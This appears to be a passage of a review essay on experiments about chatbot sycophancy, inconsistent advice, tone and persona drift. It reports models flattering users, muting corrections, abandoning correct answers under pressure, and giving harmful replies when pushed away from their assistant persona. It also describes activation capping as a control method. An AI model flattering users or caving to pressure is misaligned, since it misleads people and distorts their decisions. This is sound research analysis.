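The result for the Reddit quarrels is weaker evidence of flattery than it seems. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so choosing at random would have cleared half of the posters. People's rate was zero only because the researchers had picked posts in which people had judged the poster to be at fault. A model with poor moral judgement could therefore score as badly as one that flatters. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a test that separates the two better. They gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 quarrels, each told once from each side. In 25 per cent of them, it told both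 parties that they were not at fault. When instructed to put accuracy before agreement, it still did so in 19 per cent. In some of these quarrels, perhaps nobody was at fault.

### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom readers of the Reddit forum had judged to be wrong in a quarrel. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

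Everyone then rated how right they had been, from 1 to 7. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to improve matters, and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these three ratings to measure willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows how much the people who received agreement differed from the others.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
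|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real quarrels, as one would expect, since people know more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does. Still, one point on a seven-point scale is a lot for an eight-round conversation. Neither warmth nor telling people that the reply came from a human detectably changed these effects. Agreement had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the other one.

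The comparison has a serious weakness, though. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". No group talked to a neutral chatbot or to no chatbot, and participants gave their ratings only after the chat, so some of the 1.03-point gap may come from the second version's condemnation.

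No one had established who was at fault in the real quarrels, either. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous ones, such as those in which the participant had excluded someone or interfered in someone else's business. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and the critical chatbot told them they had not. Being less inclined to apologise does not harm someone who has done nothing wrong. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of harm in this respect, because many readers had judged who was at fault, but the participants had no real relationship to lose in them.

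The agreeable chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did, so the artificial part of the experiment was the critical chatbot. The live experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's judgement can change how people see their own quarrels, but it doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot leaves them less willing to apologise than if they hadn't used one.

### Three weeks of agreement

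*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* uses a better control, a chatbot that offers several perspectives without taking sides. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people to test whether flattery affects people's relationships.

In a survey of 228 people, participants wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI (*d* = 0.77 and 0.64). They wanted practical advice about equally from both. Another 391 people then discussed a personal problem with a chatbot. Those who had an agreeable version reported more emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and more recognition (*d* = 0.73) than those who had a neutral one, but no better advice. The agreeable chatbot was therefore providing what people usually prefer to get from someone close to them.

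In the next study, 592 people named someone they would normally have consulted and, after the chat, imagined talking to that person about the same problem. The agreeable version made them expect to need slightly more effort to be understood (*d* = 0.18). It also made them feel more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). Because the conversations were imagined, these results are evidence only about expectations.

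In the most informative study, which lasted three weeks, researchers assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be about to do something unwise, so that uncritical approval could do harm. The table compares the agreeable group with the neutral one.

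| Outcome | Difference | *d* | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family over the chatbot | 0.37 points smaller | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | Almost none | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | Slightly lower | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | Almost none | 0.01 | No |

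People in the agreeable group saw others as much as before but enjoyed it a little less. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to people comparing the chatbot with those around them. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by those around them than by the chatbot. In the agreeable group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41 per cent of the difference in satisfaction between the groups. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to feel understood, and someone who was already having a bad month with their friends might find the chatbot more understanding by comparison.

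The difference in satisfaction is small. A random person from the agreeable group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56 per cent of the time. Satisfaction was also an exploratory outcome, which the researchers had planned to measure but not as a main test of their theory. They measured it during the three weeks, when the group without a chatbot filled in no surveys, so it is unclear whether the agreeable chatbot made people less satisfied or the neutral one made them more satisfied.

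The benefits were larger than the harms, at least during the conversations. People in the agreeable group consistently felt more understood than those in the other two groups, found the conversations more helpful, and felt better afterwards. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. But feeling better after each chat did not lead to better emotional wellbeing than in the other chatbot groups. People in the agreeable group also intended more strongly to act on the advice they received, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the advice in the other groups.

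Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects become important when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. They found no sign that the effects were concentrated in people with few friends, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI, so they may be widespread. However, three weeks is too short to tell whether a change of a fifth of a point on a satisfaction scale would grow, last for years or fade within a month as people got used to the chatbot. The change would matter much more if it grew or lasted.

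### Less willing to apologise, but no more inclined to blame

Ibrahim and colleagues ran an additional preregistered study to test whether an agreeable chatbot turns people against their friends and relatives, which could explain the drop in satisfaction. In conflict scenarios, 1,099 people talked to either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, those with the agreeable chatbot blamed the other person no more than those with the neutral one did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

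This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who found that people became surer of being right and less willing to make amends. One reason may be that the two teams asked about different things. People who feel innocent often blame the other person, but someone can decide he has nothing to apologise for without thinking worse of his brother, for example if he thinks the quarrel was a misunderstanding.

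The choice of control probably matters more. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with condemnation, which gives people a direct reason to apologise, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues compared agreement with neutrality. If much of the effect on repair came from the condemnation, that effect should be smaller in a comparison with a neutral chatbot, and any effect on blame might be too small to notice.

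Sample size is a less likely explanation. The margins of error that Cheng and colleagues report for real quarrels imply effect sizes (*d*) of roughly 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.26 for willingness to repair. If the 1,099 participants formed two equal groups, the study had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.17. It would probably have found an effect on blame as large as the effect on repair, but it could easily have missed an effect half that size.

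The blame study also casts doubt on Cheng and colleagues' tentative explanation of the effect. In their live chats, the agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often than the critical one did. They suggest that this narrows users' attention to their own side. If so, users should be better at taking the other person's perspective after talking to a neutral chatbot that presents several perspectives than after talking to an agreeable one, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no such difference. Repeating the live experiment with a neutral chatbot as a third group, and asking about both blame and apology, would resolve most of this disagreement.

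### Stronger opinions

Political opinions have no crowd verdict to compare with, but researchers can measure whether people move further from the middle of the scale. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). According to Naveed and Fain's summary, conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The comparison was with unmodified chatbots or control conditions, according to the news aggregator Particle.news in *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*. If so, extra flattery had an effect beyond that of a normal product.

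The same summary reports that chatbots instructed to disagree did not make people's views less extreme, but did make people enjoy the conversation less and want to use the chatbot less. Simply challenging people's opinions may therefore not be much of a remedy. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that Rathje and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreeable AI, and their "blindness" to its bias, may create echo chambers. It adds that the work had not yet been peer reviewed.

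Naveed and Fain found less of an effect. They had 200 people discuss three proposals with GPT-5.4-mini: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. One group used the model with no added instructions. For the other groups, they instructed it to put accuracy first, to be gently agreeable, or never to say that the user was wrong.

People changed their opinion ratings in about 37 per cent of discussions, and this share hardly differed between the versions. Views moved away from the neutral point in 28 per cent of discussions with the unmodified model, 26 per cent with the most agreeable version and 19 per cent with the accuracy version. People lost confidence in 14 per cent of discussions with the accuracy version, compared with 4 per cent with the unmodified model, although this result became borderline once the researchers corrected for the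 number of tests they had run.

These results don't refute Rathje and colleagues. With about 50 people in each group, Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest effect, and people may feel less strongly about plastic bags than about the topics in the larger experiments. The unmodified model also sided with the user's stated view 72 per cent of the time on one test of agreement, where 50 per cent would be neutral. Adding more flattery to a model like this may change little because users already get so much of it.

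Becoming more certain of an opinion is also harmless if the opinion is well-founded. The concern is that agreement strengthens good and bad views alike, much as confirming examples made people surer of wrong guesses in the number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*.

The evidence that flattery inflates people's opinion of themselves is mixed. People in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to an agreeable chatbot, according to Particle.news. In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant change in how people compared themselves with the average person (*d* = 0.06). People tended slightly to rate themselves above others in their lives (*d* = 0.11), but this could be due to chance. The boost may be real but brief, or it may depend on the chatbot telling people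 that their politics are right.

### Corrections that readers miss

A model can disagree with a user and still fail to get the message across. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines what happens when someone mentions a false belief in passing. For example, a student preparing for an astronomy exam might ask for search terms about the "fact" that sunspots peak every hundred years (the real cycle is about 11 years). The student hasn't asked whether the claim is true, so the model must decide whether and how to point out the error.

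The researchers gave seven models requests containing false claims, in five languages. The models objected in some way in 65 per cent of their replies, but usually did not say outright that the claim was wrong. They might call it "an oversimplification" or praise it before objecting. They mixed objections with praise or confirmation in 29 per cent of replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 60 per cent of its replies. The models objected less when the user attributed the claim to a textbook than to a friend, although a false claim in a textbook probably does more damage.

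To test the effect on readers, the researchers recruited 300 people, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. For each of five false statements, participants rated how accurate it was, read a model's reply to a student who had mentioned it, picked out three useful search terms, and rated the statement again. The replies were real model outputs, and each participant saw only one kind.

| Kind of reply | English and German speakers | Chinese speakers |
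|---|---|---|
| Says outright that the statement is wrong | Beliefs moved reliably towards the truth | No significant change |
| Objects only indirectly | No reliable correction | No significant change |
| Praises or confirms, then objects indirectly | No reliable correction | Beliefs changed significantly |
| Only praises or confirms | No reliable correction | No significant change |

Even after a model openly refuted a false statement, English speakers rated the statement as inaccurate only 47 per cent of the time, and German speakers 44 per cent. After indirect objections, the figure was 29 per cent for both. Length may be part of the reason, since the models' replies to such requests averaged 47 lines, of which two or three contained an objection. Participants were also looking for search terms, not checking facts. That makes the test hard, but a student would read such a reply the same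 way.

The puzzling result for Chinese speakers is weak evidence that Chinese readers respond better to tact. Their statements were different, they were better educated on average, and there were only about 25 people for each kind of reply in each language, so the result could reflect any of these things, or chance. The small groups call for caution about the other languages too. Because the researchers chose existing replies instead of rewriting one reply in four ways, the replies may also have differed in clarity or detail.

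Still, the result for English and German fits the earlier finding that hedged answers move beliefs less than plain ones. It also shows a weakness in how researchers test models, because a test that counts any objection as a success would pass a reply whose objection most readers miss or take as agreement. Making models object more often may therefore do little for users unless the objections are clear. The researchers found that starting a model's reply with "Wait a minute" led to more objections and less flattery, but sometimes also to objections to true statements.

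### Why people prefer agreement

People like a chatbot less when it clearly objects, which is a disadvantage for the company that makes it. After discussing a real quarrel, participants in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues rated the agreeable chatbot's replies 9 per cent higher in quality than the critical one's. They also rated the agreeable chatbot 8 per cent higher for competence and reliability and 9 per cent higher for honesty and good intentions, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

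Cheng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy having their good opinion of themselves confirmed, and cite research in which people judged algorithms to be fairer when the outcome favoured them. Either explanation could be right, but the alternative to the chatbot in this experiment had just told people that they had behaved immorally, and few people would go back to an adviser who did that. The ratings don't show whether people liked being flattered or just disliked being condemned.

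People still preferred an agreeable chatbot when Ibrahim and colleagues offered a neutral alternative. In their last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6 per cent chose the agreeable version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging version more often mentioned objectivity.

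People don't seem to mistake flattery for better advice, at least when they can compare chatbots. Many want something other than better advice from the conversation, which may be reasonable for a person who needs to calm down before making a decision. But 45 per cent chose a less agreeable chatbot, so a company that makes flattery the default for everyone is not giving many of its users what they want. The conversations also lasted only three rounds, which is enough to show which chatbot people like at first but too short to show which one they would be glad to have used a year later.

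Naveed and Fain found that more flattery does not necessarily make a chatbot more popular. After the policy discussions, neither of the two deliberately agreeable versions was rated significantly better than the unmodified model for satisfaction, trust or respectfulness. People gave the accuracy version lower ratings, averaging 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the unmodified model. They also found the accuracy version less respectful.

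The same versions differed greatly in reliability when a simulated user repeatedly pressed them to accept a wrong answer. At the end, the accuracy version still answered 82 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent for the unmodified model and 9 per cent for the most agreeable version. Without pressure, all of them did about equally well on ordinary questions. Participants in the opinion study never saw these failures, so their ratings are not evidence that they preferred false answers. The ratings also did not reflect how often the most agreeable version gave wrong answers under pressure.

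But the accuracy version brought its users little measurable benefit. In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. Those with the accuracy version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the gently agreeable one. Yet an AI model graded the final emails as equally good. The result might differ for a business plan, because a short complaint may leave too little room for improvement to show the value of honest criticism.

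It is also possible that people disliked the accuracy version's manner more than its disagreement. It was instructed to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, while the agreeable versions were instructed to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of agreement from that of tone.

The experiment with imagined quarrels in Cheng and colleagues' preprint offers some evidence on the separate effects of agreement and warmth, because the researchers varied them independently. When the replies had a machine-like style, people rated the agreeable one 0.61 points higher than the critical one on a scale of honesty and good intentions. When the replies sounded like a close friend, the estimated difference was about zero. The agreeable reply's advantage in willingness to use the chatbot again also fell, from 0.83 points to 0.26.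 The warm style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise.

A chatbot that criticized in a friendly way seems to have been about as effective as one that criticized coldly, and nearly as welcome as one that flattered. The evidence is thin, since the differences between the styles were only just statistically significant and participants were judging someone else's quarrel. Still, it suggests that a chatbot could be kind while stating an objection plainly enough for the user to notice it.

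## Experiments in which the answers vary

In most experiments so far, researchers had the assistant consistently argue for one answer or take the user's side. Ordinary chatbots, however, sometimes contradict themselves within a single answer, and they give different people different answers to the same question. Users can see the contradictions and may learn something from them, but they can't see that other people got different answers unless they compare answers with each other.

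### Contradictions inside one answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Each person thought aloud while answering three questions, one on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one in mathematics. They could send as many messages as they liked but could not search the web themselves. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases. In nine of those, the participant ended up agreeing with it, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7.

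Contradictions helped some of the others. One participant wanted to know whether Tesla's first car came out before or after the founding of Dropbox. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and then to 2006. The participant noticed, spent three more rounds checking individual facts, and got the right answer.

Follow-up questions alone had much less effect. Participants went through the same questions again, using prompts such as a request to explain why the answer might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and one reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated itself.

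In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight questions with two possible answers each. The questions came from children's books of odd facts, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each one correctly. Every question came with a prepared reply from an invented assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The replies included an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

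| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, a share of roughly half. Another claimed that skin contains more water than lungs, then gave figures of 64 per cent for skin and 83 per cent for lungs. The third claimed that the platypus is the only mammal that does not bear live young, then mentioned the echidna, which also lays eggs.

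Participants agreed with 83.3 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, 69.7 per cent when it contradicted itself, and about 73 per cent when there was no explanation. Contradictions therefore seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanation, without making people much warier than they were of answers with no explanation. Participants still rated the contradictory explanations fairly highly as justifications, at 5.13 out of 7, compared with 5.59 for the consistent ones.

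This part of the experiment is weaker than the rest because Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random. They found them in three answers, which people may have recognized as wrong more easily for other reasons. All three explanations also contained the true facts, so a reader who noticed the population figures could work out the right answer. If the contradictory claims were both false, the reader would have less information for working it out.

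None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether a slip would make people reject a right answer. This matters for a good chatbot because many of its slips will be in otherwise sound answers, like GPT-5's wrong figure for how tall Mount Everest would be if the Earth were the size of a billiard ball.

In the experiment, 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when the links contradicted it. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but opened none. The people who clicked may already have been more careful, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. The links were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources that chatbots supply.

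Showing sources without an explanation protected people best against wrong answers, but it also led them to accept fewer right ones. On the figures in the table, leaving out the explanation reduces people's errors overall only if the assistant is right less than about 57 per cent of the time. Most chatbots do better than that on most questions, so showing sources alone would usually leave people with more wrong answers.

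### Several answers at once

A company could make variation visible by showing several answers side by side. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested this in *One vs. Many*, using answers from ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model. They first asked it 20 questions that invite common misconceptions, repeating or rephrasing each one, and compared the replies. Most often the replies differed only in wording, but some gave different details or conflicting main answers.

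The researchers then had 252 people read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Participants answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's ability.

People rated the AI as less capable when the passages disagreed. The evidence that disagreement helped them understand the subject is weaker. Average scores were about the same whether or not the passages agreed. Disagreement was linked to higher scores only after Lee and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were right and whether a right one came first, and then only for people who read two passages, not three. Some people who read three seem to have chosen the answer that most of the passages gave, including one who felt confident because Germany "came out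 twice out of the three passages".

The researchers also counted how many people gave up their own first answer. When there was only one passage, or when all the passages agreed, 54 of the 57 people who had started with a different answer adopted the AI's. When two passages agreed and a third differed, only 38 of 54 adopted the majority's answer. People switched to the majority's answer at similar rates whether it was right (27 of 38) or wrong (11 of 16). The numbers are small, but they suggest that disagreement made people rely less on the AI without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

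In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* ("stochasticity" means randomness), Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) studied 19 people, nearly all graduate students at one university. Each participant considered the same question three times, seeing one GPT-4 answer, ten answers, or ten answers with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. The researchers found no significant difference in trust, mental effort, or how human the model seemed. With so few participants, the study could have detected only a large effect.

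The interviews are more informative, though the evidence is preliminary. They show that people can interpret variation in opposite ways. One participant, faced with conflicting solutions to a logic puzzle, concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. Another thought that a range of different facts showed how much the model knew. A third found variation human, since a person asked the same question ten times would also give different answers. This participant, who had asked for advice about work and leisure, also trusted a set of answers more than a single one because the set would always include something they approved of. If many users choose this way, a list of varied answers could be as flattering as an agreeable chatbot.

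Agreement between the answers impressed people too. One participant said that if the main answer stayed the same each time, they wouldn't even check Google. This is risky because most of the answers can share the same mistake, as they did with the logic puzzle. The task is to work out which of three women has an elder brother. One clue is that Keira is the oldest child in her family, so she can't have one. The right answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce begin by naming Keira.

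### When disagreement is a warning

A little arithmetic shows when a second answer is useful. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If a user asks twice, in two separate conversations:

P(the answers disagree) = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

P(both are wrong) = (1 − *p*)²

If *p* is 0.9, the answers disagree 18 per cent of the time and are both wrong only 1 per cent of the time. The first answer is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so the second exposes nine out of ten of those errors. If *p* is 0.2, as it might be for the puzzle about Keira, both answers are wrong 64 per cent of the time and the second exposes only one error in five. In general, the chance that a second answer exposes an error in the first is *p*. Asking twice therefore works best on questions that the model usually gets right, and fails when the model keeps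 giving the same wrong answer.

A user also can't tell from a disagreement which answer is wrong. In half of the cases where the two answers differed, the first was right. A conflict is a good reason to check another source, but not to prefer the second answer. Even when the answers agree, both may be wrong.

The two conversations have to be separate. If the user repeats the question in the same conversation, the model may stay consistent with its first answer, or it may change that answer because the repetition looks like an objection.

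### Different answers for different people

Most users stop after one answer. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested what happens when that answer could easily have been the opposite. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed one of these answers to each participant in an online experiment.

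Each participant faced one of two versions of the trolley problem, a standard dilemma in moral philosophy. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. People usually accept switching the track but not pushing the stranger.

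In both versions, people were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if they had read the advice in favour of it. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority's judgement. The advice had almost the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", so knowing that it came from a chatbot did not protect people from its influence.

People also did not realise how much the advice had influenced them. Eighty per cent said they would have made the same judgement without it. But the judgements participants thought they would have made still depended on which advice they had read. If they had been able to discount the advice, the two groups' answers would have matched. Participants were more likely to suspect that the advice had influenced others, and only 67 per cent thought the other participants would have made the same judgement without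 it.

The size of the effect is less certain. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but, as they had planned, analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. Many of the others had presumably paid less attention, so the advice probably has less influence on a typical reader. The two kinds of advice led to different judgements, but because every group received advice, the experiment can't show whether both kinds had an effect or only one.

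*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) repeated the experiment in Japan with advice from a newer model, GPT-4. Each of the 1,814 participants received advice on one of four decisions. The study also added a comparison group of 111 people, who had answered all four without advice a few weeks earlier. Advice again changed judgements about switching the track, but had no significant effect on judgements about pushing the stranger.

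Ikeda suggests that pushing someone provokes a strong negative emotion that advice can't easily overcome. Another possible explanation is the difference in method, because Ikeda analysed everyone, including people who may barely have read the advice. The other two decisions were practical. When people chose between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year, advice to wait changed their choices, but ChatGPT's advice to take the money now did not. Advice also affected whether they preferred a male surgeon with 20 years' experience or a female surgeon with 30.

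Ikeda asked GPT-4 to write arguments for both sides, so these results measure how people respond to conflicting advice, not how often GPT-4 gives it. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 persuaded most participants of whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it, which suggests that people still respond this way to later models.

People who received opposite advice on the trolley problem could not notice the inconsistency, because each person saw only their own reply. The same can happen to two people in one household, as in the quarrels where GPT-5.4-mini told each party that they were not at fault. They would discover the contradiction only by comparing their chats.

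Even a survey of the whole population could miss the effect. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a dilemma on which they would otherwise split evenly. Half receive advice for the sacrifice and half against it, and the advice changes, say, 75 people's minds in each group. Then 325 people in the first group approve of the sacrifice, and 175 in the second. The total is still 500, although 150 people hold a view they would not otherwise have held.

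If everyone had received the advice in favour, 650 would have approved. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* raises this concern, noting that people send ChatGPT about a billion messages a day, so a consistent moral leaning could influence a whole society. Making a chatbot more consistent would remove chance from the advice each user gets, but it could move everyone in the same direction, which would be an improvement only if that direction were good.

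### Medical advice for the public

For most medical questions, some answers are clearly better than others, so chance differences between users are harder to excuse. In a trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public used language models to help them identify a relevant condition and decide on an appropriate next step in ten clinical scenarios. Any errors in the models' replies came from the models themselves and were not planted by the researchers.

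Blanchard and colleagues report that people with a model's help identified relevant conditions and chose appropriate next steps less often than the same kind of model did by itself. They also did no better than people who relied on their usual resources. A high score on a medical test is therefore poor evidence that a model will help patients.

Some of what the models knew must not have reached the participants through the conversations. In Cheng and Chan's experiment with medical exam questions, reading a model's analysis did improve people's accuracy, but those participants had medical training and the questions already contained the relevant facts. A patient has to decide which facts to mention. Someone who describes a headache but leaves out a stiff neck may get reassuring advice that is reasonable for what they typed. A patient may also receive good advice and fail to recognise or follow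 it.

The trial's overall result doesn't show how much of the loss came from variation in the answers. Researchers could measure this by submitting each participant's exact words to the model 100 times and counting how often the advice changed. They could then repeat the test with small changes of wording that make no medical difference. If the advice often changed from "see a doctor today" to "rest at home", a patient's outcome would depend on luck, and the patient wouldn't know it.

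Patients could uncover some of this variation by asking again in a new conversation, but they have little reason to if the first answer satisfies them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question after 65 per cent of the wrong answers that came with neither an explanation nor sources, and after 28 per cent of those that came with an explanation alone. It would be more reliable for the company to generate several answers and tell the user when they conflict on something important. This would catch errors that vary from one answer to the next, but not those the model makes every time.

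### Changes of tone

An assistant's manner can vary even when its information stays the same. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues had 115 people, most of them young, talk to a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence to low, medium or high. For the other 57, they varied two kinds of empathy. Each person had 18 exchanges with the chatbot. After every two, the person rated it and its settings changed.

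Raising the chatbot's competence from low to high increased trust by about 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth increased it by 0.6. Greater warmth made the chatbot seem about 1.3 points more human, but competence had no clear effect on how human it seemed. Both warmth and competence reduced frustration.

Kadambi and colleagues take the result to mean that trust depends less on warmth than on whether the AI's reasoning seems coherent and stable. If so, visible contradictions should damage trust more than a cold tone does. This is plausible and fits the lower ratings that Lee and colleagues' participants gave to an AI whose passages disagreed. But Kadambi and colleagues did not vary coherence separately or ask participants to rate it. They described competence to the model in terms of intelligence, efficiency, skill and confidence, any of which could have won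 people's trust.

The study also can't show how people react to an unpredictable change of tone, because every participant talked to a chatbot whose tone kept changing. There was no comparison group whose chatbot kept the same tone. A drop in trust after a cold reply could be a reaction to the coldness or to the change.

None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of unpredictable changes in tone or persona. A trial could do so with four groups that receive the same information. The chatbot would be warm throughout for one group and cool throughout for another. It would turn from warm to cool halfway through for the other two, only one of which would be warned beforehand. If only the unwarned group became distressed or lost trust, the harm would come from the surprise. If the warned group reacted just as strongly, the loss of warmth would be the more likely cause, and a warning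 would do little to help.

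## Tests of chatbots with scripted users

Some researchers use simulated users to test how a chatbot behaves over a long conversation. They write the user's messages in advance or have another language model generate them, then score the chatbot's replies.

Researchers can repeat a scripted conversation with other chatbots and compare them. No real person takes part, so the scores measure only what a chatbot would write. These tests suit the study of drift because drift is a change in the model.

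### A direction inside the model

Most of these tests score text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, also looked inside three openly available models for a sign that they were leaving their usual persona. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A list of numbers can stand for a position in space, just as two numbers give a position on a map, and the difference between two positions is a direction. The researchers found the direction they wanted in four steps:

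1. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, and to answer 240 questions as each one under five different sets of instructions.
2. They averaged the activations over the answers in which the model really did play the character, which gave a position for each character.
3. They did the same for answers that the model gave as an ordinary assistant.
4. They subtracted the average position of the characters from the position of the assistant.

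The result is the Assistant Axis. The position of a reply's activations along it indicates how assistant-like the model is at that moment. To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues pushed the activations along it. When they told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its real one. After a push away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

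The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The messages that moved them were requests to reflect on their own nature or describe their experiences, requests to write in a particular voice, and disclosures of emotional distress. Distressed users may therefore be among the least likely to get the steady assistant that the company trained.

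However, Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends more on the user's latest message than on where the model was before. The content of that message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Some of the apparent drift in the model may therefore come from the user's messages becoming more intimate or stranger as the conversation goes on. A model can also move back. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a broker of insider information, and a run of practical questions brought it back towards the assistant end. It then refused a request about fake passports in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests.

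### Distance from the assistant, and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues tested whether a displaced persona is dangerous by having a model play a role and answer a harmless question, then asking it something harmful, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They combined 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis therefore accounts statistically for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in harmful replies.

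A persona's distance from the model's usual assistant persona explains only part of how often its replies are harmful. Much of the rest depends on which persona the model adopts. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Models that stayed close to the assistant persona very rarely gave harmful replies. The researchers changed the persona by telling the model to play a role, so the correlation between distance and harm can't show how often a long, ordinary conversation ends in a harmful reply.

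They also tried to hold the persona in place, with a method called activation capping. It sets a floor for the model's position on the axis and corrects any reply that falls below it:

correction = floor − position, if the position is below the floor, and otherwise 0

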